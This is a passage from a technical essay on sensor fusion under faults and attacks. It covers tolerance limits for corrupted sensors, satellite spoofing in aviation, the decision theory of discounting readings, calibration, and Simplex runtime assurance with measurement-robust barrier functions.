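| 50 readings (5 seconds) | 0% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| 200 readings (20 seconds) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Waiting longer solved the problem of random errors but didn't help with the hidden one. Even the 0.5% in the second row is no better than that check's false-alarm rate.

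An attack can go undetected and still fail. To stay hidden, the attacker has to keep the false interval overlapping the fused one, which limits the error in any single estimate of speed. But a controller that calculates position from speed accumulates these errors, so a constant error of 0.2 metres per second puts the position off by 120 metres after ten minutes.

### Systems that move

Marzullo's basic method combines sensors that measure the same quantity at the same moment. A moving vehicle offers more to check against, because its position and speed have to fit together over time. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many corrupted sensors such a system can tolerate. Their model is

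x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, A describes how it changes from one step to the next, C describes what each sensor measures, and y is the set of readings. The attacker adds e to the readings, where e is zero for untouched sensors and can be anything for the rest. The attacker targets the same sensors at every step.

A system is observable if its readings over time are enough to work out its complete state. The controller can recover the state despite any s corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after the removal of any 2s sensors. (Fawzi and colleagues put this slightly differently: any difference between two states must show up on more than 2s sensors. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) gives the version with removal.)

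The 2 is needed because two different sets of s false sensors can produce the same readings. Suppose that after 2s sensors are removed, the remaining ones cannot distinguish state a from state b. Suppose also that half of the removed sensors show b and the other half show a. The true state could be a, with the first half false, or b, with the second half false. Both explanations require exactly s false sensors and fit all the readings, so no software can choose between them. With two altimeters and one attacker, s is 1, so removing 2s sensors leaves none. With three altimeters, one remains, so the system can tolerate one false reading, as in ordinary voting.

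The condition is more revealing when sensors measure different things. A car on a straight road with three position sensors and two speed sensors can work out its speed from successive positions, but not its position from speed alone. Removing any two sensors leaves at least one position sensor, so the car can tolerate one corrupted sensor. To tolerate two, it would have to stay observable after losing any four, but the remaining sensor might measure only speed. If two position sensors both read 100 metres too far ahead, the correct one is in the minority, and the speed sensors can't reveal the error because a constant offset doesn't change the speed.

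Fawzi and colleagues prove that a system can only tolerate corruption in fewer than half of its sensors, and that almost all systems can tolerate the highest whole number below half. For five sensors that limit is two, which the car does not reach. "Almost all" refers to all possible values of A and C, but in real machines many of those values are exactly zero, because a speed sensor does not respond to position. Designers therefore can't assume their own system reaches the limit. Checking can be slow, since the straightforward method may have to examine every possible subset of sensors, about a million for 20 sensors.

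Waiting for more readings can increase the number of corrupted sensors the controller tolerates, but only until it has as many rounds of readings as there are quantities in the state, or two rounds for the car.

Even when the state can be recovered, it may be hard to compute. The ideal method finds the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings, but no known method does this quickly in every case. Fawzi and colleagues instead minimise the total size of the discrepancies, which is faster but may tolerate fewer corrupted sensors. When several sensors measure one fixed quantity, this calculation gives the median of their readings, which many voting rules also use.

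The model leaves out noise, and *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes that the condition guarantees exact recovery only without it. With noise, small errors added by an attacker can go undetected among ordinary ones, as they did on the LandShark. The model also assumes linear dynamics, which most vehicles don't have.

A controller can't avoid the limit by turning readings directly into commands without first estimating the system's state. Fawzi and colleagues show that if any such rule keeps the system stable despite the attacks, the state can also be recovered from the readings. Within their model, this should apply to trained networks as well as hand-written rules.

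### False satellite signals in aviation

All these limits depend on the number of sensors, but designers have to count several sensors as one if the same false signal can mislead them all. The clearest example is satellite navigation, where airliners now regularly encounter interference. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals so that the receiver loses its position, while spoofing imitates them so that the receiver calculates a false position. An aircraft with two receivers will usually detect jamming, but spoofing may give both receivers the same false position.

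The most consistent official figures cover lost signals, which mostly reflect jamming and faults. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Spoofing figures come mainly from reports. According to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026), reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, while spoofing incidents rose by 193%, almost tripling. The FAA counted an average of 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide in June 2025, as FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* notes. (GNSS stands for global navigation satellite systems, of which GPS is one.)

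IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) counts 36,253 reports of interference from January 2023 to September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights, far below the recorded rate of signal loss. The two figures come from different data programmes, and some losses have harmless causes, but crews probably don't report every event. Part of the rise in spoofing reports may come from crews learning to recognise spoofing. Still, Franklin's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a post in EASA's air operations community, describes a significant increase in Europe and other regions. IATA-ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) describes a significant increase in signal losses over Latin America and the Caribbean since September 2025.

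Some spoofing is easy to recognise afterwards. EASA maps interference from the positions that aircraft broadcast, and treats an impossible speed between two positions, such as 30 kilometres in ten seconds, as a possible sign of spoofing. A false position that drifts gradually from the true one would pass this check.

Flight crews' main defence is to compare satellite positions with other navigation sources. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, lists this as a way to reduce the risk, along with receiving several satellite systems, such as GPS and Galileo. Using several systems helps if the attacker imitates only one of them.

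Marzullo's method shows what a cross-check can achieve. In an invented example, an aircraft is about 300 kilometres along its route. Its inertial unit, uncorrected for three hours, is accurate to within 6 kilometres, a ground beacon to within 1 kilometre, and the satellite receiver to within 0.1 kilometres. We assume that at most one source is false.

| Satellite position | Inertial interval | Beacon interval | Fused interval | Conclusion |
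|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 km | [294, 306] | [299, 301] | [299, 301] | Satellite position is false |
| 304 km | [294, 306] | [299, 301] | [299, 304.1] | Satellite or beacon is false |

In the first row, the crew can safely discount the satellite position. In the second, the receiver's usual precision is no reason to prefer the satellite position, because a spoofed position looks just as precise. The crew or the software needs another source, such as a second beacon. The inertial position also has to be independent of the satellite readings. If they have been correcting it, the false signal may have shifted it.

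Other equipment may still be using the false position after the crew have recognised it. IATA lists the loss of terrain and wind-shear functions among the effects of interference. A crew who have seen false terrain warnings in an area of spoofing might learn to ignore them, and then ignore a real one. An unnecessary climb uses some fuel and time, so it is much easier to justify discounting the satellite position than the warning.

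### Cameras, radar and lidar

The limits on how many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate also apply to a self-driving car, but engineers have to count the sensors separately for each thing the car must detect. A car with a camera, a lidar and a radar has three sources for whether something is 40 metres ahead, so it could in principle tolerate one false source. It has only the camera for the colour of a traffic light, so it can't tolerate any false source there. A second camera would help if an attacker had tampered with the first one's data, but not if the deception were in the scene, because both cameras would record it. A single misleading object could also deceive the camera and the lidar together, which would defeat a majority vote among the three sensors.

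In a car with two separate channels, such as Mobileye's, the braking rule determines which kind of deception is easier. If the car brakes when either channel detects an obstacle, an attacker must deceive both to hide a real obstacle but only one to create an imaginary one. If it brakes only when both do, the reverse is true. The first rule is usually safer, though an attacker could use it to make cars brake suddenly on a motorway.

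Networks that merge the sensors have no setting like f, so their designers can't derive such limits directly. Tests with ordinary faults also reveal little about how well a network handles deception. The walking robots in earlier sections coped with covered lenses, torches and mirrors, but nobody had chosen those disturbances by studying the network's weaknesses. In Park and colleagues' tests, the same 20-second check caught every random error but none of the hidden ones. That check was hand-written and dealt with speed sensors, so the figures don't apply to a learned gate. But a gate could well have a similar gap, because an attacker can look for images that keep it open. To measure how well a network handles deception, testers have to search for the errors that do it most harm, since random errors will rarely include them.

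## When is a learned controller justified in discounting a reading?

A controller that doubts a sensor risks either acting on a bad reading or ignoring a good one, whether the suspected cause is an attacker or a loose wire. Which risk it should take depends on how likely the reading is to be bad and how much harm each mistake would do.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that a reading is bad, given everything else the controller knows. Let C_bad be the cost of acting on a bad reading and C_good the cost of ignoring a good one. Discounting the reading has the lower expected cost when

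p × C_bad > (1 − p) × C_good

or, equivalently, when the odds of a fault, p / (1 − p), are greater than C_good / C_bad. If acting on a bad reading costs ten times as much as ignoring a good one, the controller should discount the reading whenever p is above 1 in 11. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives the textbook form of this rule, which minimises the average cost.

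Suppose a lander's altimeter reading jumps by 3 kilometres. The chance of a sensor failure in that second is one in a million, and the chance that the ground really drops away is one in a thousand. If both would produce the same reading, terrain is about a thousand times likelier. Discounting the reading then makes sense only if acting on a bad reading costs over a thousand times as much as ignoring a good one. For a lander, either mistake can mean a crash, so the cost ratio is close to 1 and the controller should believe the altimeter. (HAKUTO-R's hand-written rule did the opposite.)

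The answer depends on the location and the reading. Over a mapped plain, where the chance of a real jump might be one in a billion, a fault would be a thousand times more likely than terrain. Or suppose that half of all failures make the altimeter read exactly zero, while only one real jump in ten million does. Even over rough ground, a reading of zero would then be 5,000 times more likely to come from a fault than from terrain.

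An innovation test does not make this comparison, because it has no model of faults. *Particle-Filter-Enabled Real-Time Sensor Fault Detection Without a Model of Faults* (2016) explains that, without such a model, designers can cap the rate of wrongly excluded sensors but cannot calculate the rate of missed faults. The rate of missed faults can be high even when false alarms are rare. In a simulated wind farm, the detector in *Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (2026) had a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% but missed three of nine faults. In all three, a sensor read 5% or 10% too high.

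*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applies the cost rule to objects that a camera network detects. Its setting λ is the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object, and the software keeps a detection if its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ at 99, it keeps anything with at least a 1% chance of being real. The usual alternative is to fix an acceptable miss rate and accept whatever false alarms result. With a threshold set on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects, the network missed 28% to 36% at night. Lower thresholds brought the miss rate back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

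A controller often has more than two options, and the best one may not match the most likely explanation for a reading. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) simulated an oilfield where a reading could be off because of a worn instrument, the weather or an attack. It assigned illustrative costs to each response, such as 60 for ignoring an attack and 8 for treating a worn instrument as an attack. The table gives the average cost per simulated episode, first with all causes equally common and then with 88% of episodes normal and 2% attacks.

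| Policy | Causes equally common | Mostly normal |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest cause | 8.80 | 1.34 |
| Treat every alarm as an attack | 4.28 | 1.59 |
| Choose the lowest expected cost | 3.74 | 0.95 |
| Same, with the option of asking an analyst | 3.18 | 0.81 |
| Same, but decide six hours later | 2.56 | 0.74 |

Acting on the most likely cause did badly in the first column because the software recognised only 42% of attacks at the time of the alarm. Six hours later, it recognised 73%. The bottom row assumes that waiting does no harm. If an ongoing attack adds more than about 0.23 to 0.50 units of loss an hour, deciding at once is better. A car has far less time to wait, but the same calculation applies.

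### Can the evidence identify the faulty part?

The rule needs a probability for each source, but the evidence may show only that something is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) distinguishes fault detection, which determines whether there is a fault, from fault identification, which determines which part has it. Identification is harder, and a system's design limits how many faults it can identify.

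Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, took the limit from research on groups of computers that test one another. A sound unit reports correctly on the units it tests, while a faulty one may report anything. If any t of n units may be faulty, the test results always identify them only if

n ≥ 2t + 1

and at least t other units test each one. (A third condition concerns how the tests connect different parts of the system.)

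Suppose five units stand in a ring and each tests the next. Unit 5 reports that unit 1 is faulty, unit 1 reports that unit 2 is faulty, and the other three tests pass. If there is only one fault, it must be in unit 1, because that alone explains both reports. If there may be two, unit 2 could also be faulty, or unit 1's report about it could be wrong. Both explanations fit every result. Five units are enough to identify two faults, but only if they run more tests on each other.

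The 2022 paper applies this to Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software, in a driving simulator. The team monitored the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the module that fuses their outputs. Eighteen tests compared these outputs in pairs, checking whether they contained the same number of obstacles, in the same places and of the same types. How many faults the tests can always identify depends on how reliable the tests are:

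| What a test may miss | Faults the system can always identify |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Up to 5 |
| Cases where everything it compares is faulty | Up to 3 |
| Any fault | None |

The paper describes tests of the last kind as the easiest to build. The obstacle count is easy because it checks only the total, so it still passes if the camera misses a cyclist but reports an obstacle that isn't there.

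The guarantee covers the worst case, and the monitors often did well without it. The best method, which learned from examples how reliable each test and module was, correctly judged 93% of possible faults as present or absent. A fixed order of trust, with radar first and the camera last, scored 92%. These figures overstate performance because most possible faults are absent at any moment. The learned method found about 67% of the actual faults, and about 85% of the faults it named were real. Raising an alarm whenever a test failed was a more accurate way to tell whether anything was wrong (89% against 77% for the learned method), because the learned method sometimes dismissed a failed test as a false alarm.

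In another simulated scene, the radar detected a deer crossing the road but the camera did not. The monitor correctly identified the camera as the faulty sensor 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. But the deer then moved out of the radar's view. The camera and lidar both missed it, so their readings matched and the alarm stopped. A controller that readmits a source as soon as the disagreement ends would have started using the camera again at that point.

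Sensors may also conflict when neither is faulty. Possenti and colleagues point out that when a camera and a lidar are misaligned, changing their weights cannot remove the offset between them. The controller has to correct the alignment, because discounting either one would waste a working sensor.

A controller can sometimes work out which reading to trust by moving. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a space robot that predicts what its vision tests would show under each possible fault, then turns in the direction that would best distinguish between the explanations. For example, if the camera finds few features to track, turning it towards a textured surface can show whether the cause is the lens or the view. The method penalises large departures from the planned path and assumes only one fault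 at a time, an assumption that a common-cause fault could violate.

### Can a network know when it does not know?

A learned gate produces a number between 0 and 1, but that doesn't make it the probability p in the cost rule. Researchers have three main ways to give such numbers a meaning:

| Method | What it offers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Probabilities that match observed frequencies | New data resemble the calibration data |
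| Unfamiliar-input detection | A score for how unusual an input looks to the network | Unfamiliar inputs produce unusual features or low confidence |
| Conformal prediction | A limit on one kind of error, such as false alarms | Old and new examples are exchangeable, so their order carries no information |

A network is calibrated if, among all the readings to which it gives a 10% chance of being bad, 10% are bad. The cost rule requires calibration. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that acting as if a calibrated forecast were correct gives the best average result of any rule that uses only the forecast. But a network can be calibrated and still be useless for choosing between readings if it gives every reading the average fault rate.

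Training can distort a network's estimate of the probability of a fault in a predictable way. Suppose a network trained with faults in 10% of its examples gives a 90% probability of a fault. The odds were 1 to 9 before the evidence and 9 to 1 after it, so the evidence multiplied them by 81. If real faults occur in one case in 1,000, the correct odds are 81 to 999, a probability of 7.5%. Designers include extra faults because the training data would otherwise contain too few for the network to learn from, but the controller then has to correct the probability for the higher fault rate in training.

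Small probabilities are also hard to estimate accurately. In the oilfield simulation, stated confidence typically differed from actual accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. A gap that size does little harm if the controller discounts readings at a threshold of 50%, but it makes the stated confidence useless at the 0.1% threshold that a cost ratio of a thousand would require. A standard correction narrowed the gap at one simulated site and widened it at the other two.

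A network's calibration may not hold when conditions change. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen on ordinary data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on satellite-image networks. Under heavy simulated cloud, one network's calibration error was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks for eight tasks. Averaging several networks helped, as did starting from large pretrained ones, but improving calibration under changed conditions often made it worse under ordinary ones. By contrast, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that calibration in current-generation image networks stayed stable under severe changes that made it much worse in older ones. All three papers deal with labelling images, so they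 are only indirect evidence about a gate that controls a vehicle.

The second method is meant to detect inputs unlike the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual versions measure something else. A network learns only the features that help with its task, so an unfamiliar object can have similar features to a familiar one. The team trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could be used to identify pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing, because the network's features for dogs resembled those for cats. Larger networks and more data did not remove the problem.

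Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be enough to decide whether to discount a reading. An unfamiliar reading can be correct, like the walking robot's view of the cardboard pillars, and a familiar-looking one can be wrong, like an image in which motion blur shifts a staircase.

Conformal prediction gives a narrow guarantee that limits the chance of a false alarm. Suppose engineers record 199 normal runs, score each by how unusual it looks, and set the alarm to go off above the 198th lowest score. If the next run is also normal and exchangeable with the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks. It sets off the alarm only if it ranks in the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The engineers don't need examples of faults or assumptions about how the errors are distributed.

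Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false when faults are rare. If one run in 1,000 has a fault and the alarm catches every one, there are about ten false alarms for each real one, so p is only about 9% when the alarm sounds. The cost rule may still justify discounting the sensor at 9%, but the false-alarm guarantee alone does not.

The bigger difficulty is that the guarantee assumes the readings are exchangeable. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses this method on a two-armed robot and warns that the guarantee does not strictly hold in use, because successive readings are related and because wear and sensor drift change the data. *SentryVLA* (2026) likewise claims no formal guarantee for its score once the robot acts on it.

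Conformal prediction can also produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability, but this guarantee can fail when conditions change. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that on deliberately corrupted photographs, the standard method failed its guarantee throughout. A version designed for such changes kept the guarantee under mild corruption, with a typical set of about seven labels out of 1,000, but it too degraded as the corruption got worse. In *ELLIPSE* (2026), a robot's path predictions had the worst coverage when calibrated on clean demonstrations. Calibrating the same network on varied data fixed much of the shortfall by making the sets far larger.

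The problem can be avoided if the change tracks something the controller can observe. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) measure a quantity such as traffic density, generate artificial data for its current value and calibrate on that data. This worked in simulation, but it requires someone to know in advance which quantity matters. A hidden sensor fault would not show up in such a measurement.

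### Training, independent evidence or caution

One position is that training should determine how much weight each sensor gets. The best argument for this is that overrides are then judged by their results. The network can learn that a noisy image is still good enough for crossing a gap, whereas a fixed rule might discard it. Training can also target a known weakness. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) found which input a two-armed robot relied on most and occasionally removed it during training. The robot then succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts with intermittent vision loss.

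The same experiment provides the strongest counterexample, which shows that good average results don't justify relying on a learned weight during a rare fault. With ordinary training, the robot succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts with full vision but only two of 30 when vision was occasionally lost. Its normal performance did not reveal this dependence on uninterrupted vision. Removing inputs at random during training did not solve the problem, because robots trained that way failed at many tasks even with full vision. *Geometry of Uncertainty* (2026) adds that severe noise in training can delay learning.

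A stricter position requires an explicit, independent reason for each override, such as a physical relation that the suspect reading breaks. The best support for this comes from the oilfield simulation, where a classifier that used physical relations between the instruments scored 0.82 (out of 1) at naming the cause of a deviation, compared with 0.58 for one that used only the raw readings. When Aljumaily and colleagues moved the first classifier to a new simulated site, its score fell to 0.15. Refitting the physical relations on 60 normal episodes raised it to 0.83 without retraining the classifier. An engineer can also check afterwards whether the reading broke the relation.

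The strongest counterexample is the A321 from Bilbao, whose hand-written rule rejected the third probe because two others disagreed with it. Their disagreement looked like independent evidence, but both had frozen. A learned controller that discounted a reading whenever two others contradicted it would make the same mistake. Independence has to mean that no plausible single cause could affect both the suspect source and the evidence against it, or both pieces of evidence. That is hard to prove, and a car may not have time to collect more evidence.

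The remaining position is that a controller may override a reading only to act more cautiously. A car might add an obstacle that its camera missed but never delete one that its camera reported. A wrong override then usually does little harm, so the controller does not need an accurate p. A proof by Kiyani and colleagues also supports caution. It shows that a decision-maker who wants protection from bad outcomes, and knows only that a prediction set probably contains the truth, should choose the action with the best worst case in that set. If the set is "clear road or pedestrian", the car should brake.

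Constant caution has a price, however. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, say that perception failures are too frequent for a car to start a safety manoeuvre at every one. They compare the scene as the car perceives it with a plausible alternative in which the suspected failure is real:

added risk = Pr(B > θ, given that A ≤ θ)

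Here A is the danger to the planned path in the perceived scene, B is the danger in the alternative, and θ is the limit of acceptable danger. Missing a car adds a lot to the danger if the car is in the planned path, but almost nothing if it will never cross that path. In 100 simulated failures, this method scored twice as high as the best existing method on a measure that combines false alarms and misses.

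The most serious counterexamples are cases where no action is clearly the cautious one. Pushing an aircraft's nose down is cautious if it is about to stall but dangerous if it is flying normally near the ground. The original software on the 737 MAX, also hand-written, was meant as a protection of this kind. A lander with an uncertain altitude can't stop and wait, because it will run out of fuel if it descends too slowly and crash if it descends too fast. Even braking can cause a crash if a lorry is following closely. In such cases a rule to be cautious doesn't settle which risk to take, so the controller must again estimate how likely each outcome is and how much harm it would do.

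### Conditions for permission

None of the three positions is enough on its own, but their arguments and counterexamples suggest five conditions under which a learned controller may discount a reading.

| Condition | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The other sources and tests can identify the bad reading | Proof, for an assumed number of faults and reliability of the tests. Choosing those assumptions takes judgement. |
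| The odds of a fault, corrected to real fault rates, exceed the cost ratio | Proof that the rule is best if the probabilities are right. The probabilities rest on experiment and the costs on judgement. |
| Conditions resemble those in which engineers calibrated the controller | Experiment |
| The controller can continue or stop safely without the reading | Experiment |
| If either choice could be disastrous, designers have decided beforehand which risk to take | Judgement |

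The first condition has an exception. If one action is safe whichever source is wrong, the controller can take it without identifying the fault. For example, a car on an empty road can slow down when its camera and radar disagree.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook because it concerns the controller's skill rather than the sensor. If a walking robot's camera image turns completely black in daylight, the most likely explanation by far is a fault, whether the robot is on flat ground or at the edge of a gap. But the robot can discount the image and carry on only if it is on flat ground, and it should stop if it is at the gap.

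## How can an override be limited while the system is running?

Even under the five conditions in the previous section, a learned controller will sometimes discount a correct reading. Engineers can limit the harm with runtime assurance, in which a runtime monitor hands control to a simpler fallback if the machine gets too close to danger. The monitor only has to check whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe, not whether the override was justified.

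### A simple controller behind a complex one

The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of Sha's 2001 article, Foo writes that a reliable system needs a simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions, and that building two different controllers is not enough.

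A Simplex system has a complex controller, which may be a neural network, and a fallback controller simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor tracks the state of the machine, and a switching rule determines which controller's commands take effect. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses this design as the basis for supervising learned controllers.

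Aviation has a standard for such systems, ASTM F3269, written mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), requires designers to set two boundaries. The outer one marks the limits of safe operation, and the system has failed if the aircraft crosses it. The monitor switches to the fallback at the inner one, while there is still room to keep the aircraft from crossing the outer one.

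Designers may use the system only where a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can handle it. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains that the monitor and fallback must also meet the level of assurance that the complex controller's job demands. These parts can be much simpler than the network they supervise, which makes certification easier.

Proving a fallback safe in advance can be difficult too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

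### One switch, step by step

Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at 10 metres per second. Its fallback controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The monitor checks ten times a second, and switching to the fallback takes 0.3 seconds. Until the switch takes effect, the complex controller may still be accelerating the drone at 5 metres per second squared.

Before letting the complex controller continue, the monitor has to allow for 0.4 seconds of the worst it could do: 0.1 seconds until the next check and 0.3 seconds for the switch. At a speed of v, the drone therefore needs

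distance = 0.4v + 0.4 + (v + 2)² / 10

The first two terms are the distance it covers in those 0.4 seconds, and the last is the braking distance from its new, higher speed.

| Time | Distance to wall | Speed | Distance needed | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 19.3 m | 10.0 m/s | 18.8 m | Complex controller keeps control |
| 0.1 s | 18.3 m | 10.5 m/s | 20.2 m | Monitor orders the switch |
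| 0.4 s | 14.9 m | 12.0 m/s | – | Fallback starts braking |
| 2.8 s | 0.5 m | 0 m/s | – | Drone has stopped |

If the monitor had waited for one more check, the drone would have hit the wall at about 4.4 metres per second. The last chance to prevent the crash came between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, when the drone was still more than 17 metres from the wall and had not yet broken any limit.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states the general rule that the complex controller may not run for another interval if that could lead to an unsafe state before or after the switch to the fallback. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to apply this rule. Engineers find the states from which the fallback can always keep the system safe, then shrink that set by the furthest the system could move in one time step.

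Sensor delays also increase the distance the drone needs. If the distance readings are 0.2 seconds old, the drone flying at 10 metres per second needs 23.8 metres instead of 18.8. ASTM F3269 requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

### Limits on the override itself

Switching is a last resort. Engineers can also limit an override directly, by restricting its weight, authority, duration or direction.

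A limit on weight sets a floor for each source. With n sources and a floor of f, the software can calculate

final weight = f + (1 − nf) × learned weight

Suppose three altimeters read 1,000, 1,004 and 1,300 metres, and a network gives the third no weight and the others half each. A minimum weight of 10% per altimeter changes the weights to 45%, 45% and 10%, which raises the estimate from 1,002 to 1,032 metres. If the third altimeter is right, the new estimate is still 268 metres too low.

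A floor helps more in a filter that carries its estimate forward. Suppose each reading moves the estimate by at least 2% of the gap between them. At ten readings a second, a correct sensor then closes 87% of the initial gap in ten seconds if nothing else pulls the estimate away. Like ArduPilot's clipping, the floor prevents lock-out but lets a faulty sensor pull the estimate as far as a correct one would. ANYmal's gate has no floor.

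A limit on authority keeps commands within a fixed range, regardless of the controller's estimates. The redesigned 737 MAX, for example, limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser. Such a limit works without identifying the faulty sensor, but a command within the range can still be wrong. At 30 metres per second, a car heading 1° off the direction of its lane drifts a metre sideways in about two seconds. Similarly, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that checks on the vehicle's immediate safety were not enough to keep its mission correct when high-level commands were faulty.

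A limit on duration matters most when an estimate replaces a sensor. Suppose a drone discounts its satellite receiver and calculates its position from an accelerometer with a constant bias b of 0.01 metres per second squared. With no other sensor to correct it, the position error after t seconds is

error = ½bt²

The error reaches 18 metres after a minute. If the drone has a safety margin of 5 metres, the override can last √(2 × 5 / 0.01), or about 32 seconds. Doubling the margin to 10 metres extends this to only about 45 seconds, because the error grows with the square of time.

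The calculation assumes that the estimate was perfect when the override began. Small initial errors shorten the limit considerably:

| Error when the override begins | Time until the position is 5 m wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 32 seconds |
| Speed wrong by 0.1 m/s | 23 seconds |
| Speed wrong by 0.1 m/s and position by 1 m | 20 seconds |

The fallback also needs time. If the drone takes five seconds to stop, the limit in the bottom row is really 15 seconds.

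Designers also have to decide what happens when an override's time limit expires. On Qantas Flight 72, a hand-written rule went back to using the probes after 1.2 seconds without checking them again, and the aircraft dived. A timer on a learned override could cause the same kind of accident. A safer timer triggers the fallback unless a fresh check has shown that the sensor is working.

A limit on direction lets an override make the machine more cautious but never less. The software can calculate a command with and without the override and use the safer one. Suppose an override would discount a car's radar, and the safe speed with the radar is 20 metres per second. The car stays at 20 if the safe speed without the radar is 25, but slows to 12 if it is 12. This works only where one direction is clearly safer.

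### Allowing for measurement error

Simplex replaces one controller's commands with another's all at once. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this with safety filters that adjust commands gradually. Many such filters use a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the machine is from danger. It is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. In its simplest form, the condition is

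rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. In words, the machine may approach the limit only at a speed proportional to the remaining margin. If h is a robot's distance from a wall and α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, but at only 1 metre per second from 2 metres away. (This assumes that it can change speed instantly.) The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the one the controller requested.

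This requires the true distance, but the software has only an estimate. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, added an allowance for the error. Let x̂ be the state estimate, u the command and ε the largest error the estimate could have. The condition becomes

A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − ε(c₁ + c₂‖u‖) ≥ −αh(x̂)

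Here A is the rate at which h would change without any command, and Bu is the effect of the command. The constants c₁ and c₂ describe how much an error in the state estimate could affect the calculation, and ‖u‖ is the size of the command. The command therefore has to meet the ordinary condition by a margin large enough to make it safe for every state within ε of the estimate.

For the robot and the wall, this simplifies to

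speed towards the wall ≤ α × (estimated distance − ε)

With an estimated distance of 10 metres and α at 0.5, larger errors leave fewer permitted speeds:

| Largest possible error, ε | Permitted speed towards the wall |
|---|---|
| 0 m | Up to 5 m/s |
| 2 m | Up to 4 m/s |
| 6 m | Up to 2 m/s |
| 10 m | None |
| 12 m | None, and the robot must back away at 1 m/s or more |

The c₂ term is zero here, but it matters when the effect of a command is uncertain. If a robot's heading is uncertain, for example, a large command in any direction could be dangerous. When ε is large enough, there may be no command that meets the condition. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often let the software break the condition at a penalty, so that it always produces a command. The guarantee no longer holds when the condition is broken.

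In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated Segway whose position estimate was 0.4 metres short of its true position. When commanded to drive at 1 metre per second, the Segway crossed the safety limit after three seconds with an ordinary filter but stayed within it with the robust one. They then demonstrated the robust filter on a real Segway that estimated its position with a stereo camera.

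*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the method requires a known bound on the error. A sensor conflict puts that bound in doubt. Suppose a radar places the wall 10 metres away and a camera places it at 16. If either could be right, the estimate should be 13 metres with an ε of 3, which permits a speed of 5 metres per second. If a learned controller discounts the radar and reports 16 metres with an ε of 0.5, the filter permits 7.75 metres per second, which is over 50% too fast if the radar is right. So an override should not reduce ε unless independent evidence has ruled out the discounted reading.

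### A learned part that sets only the mix

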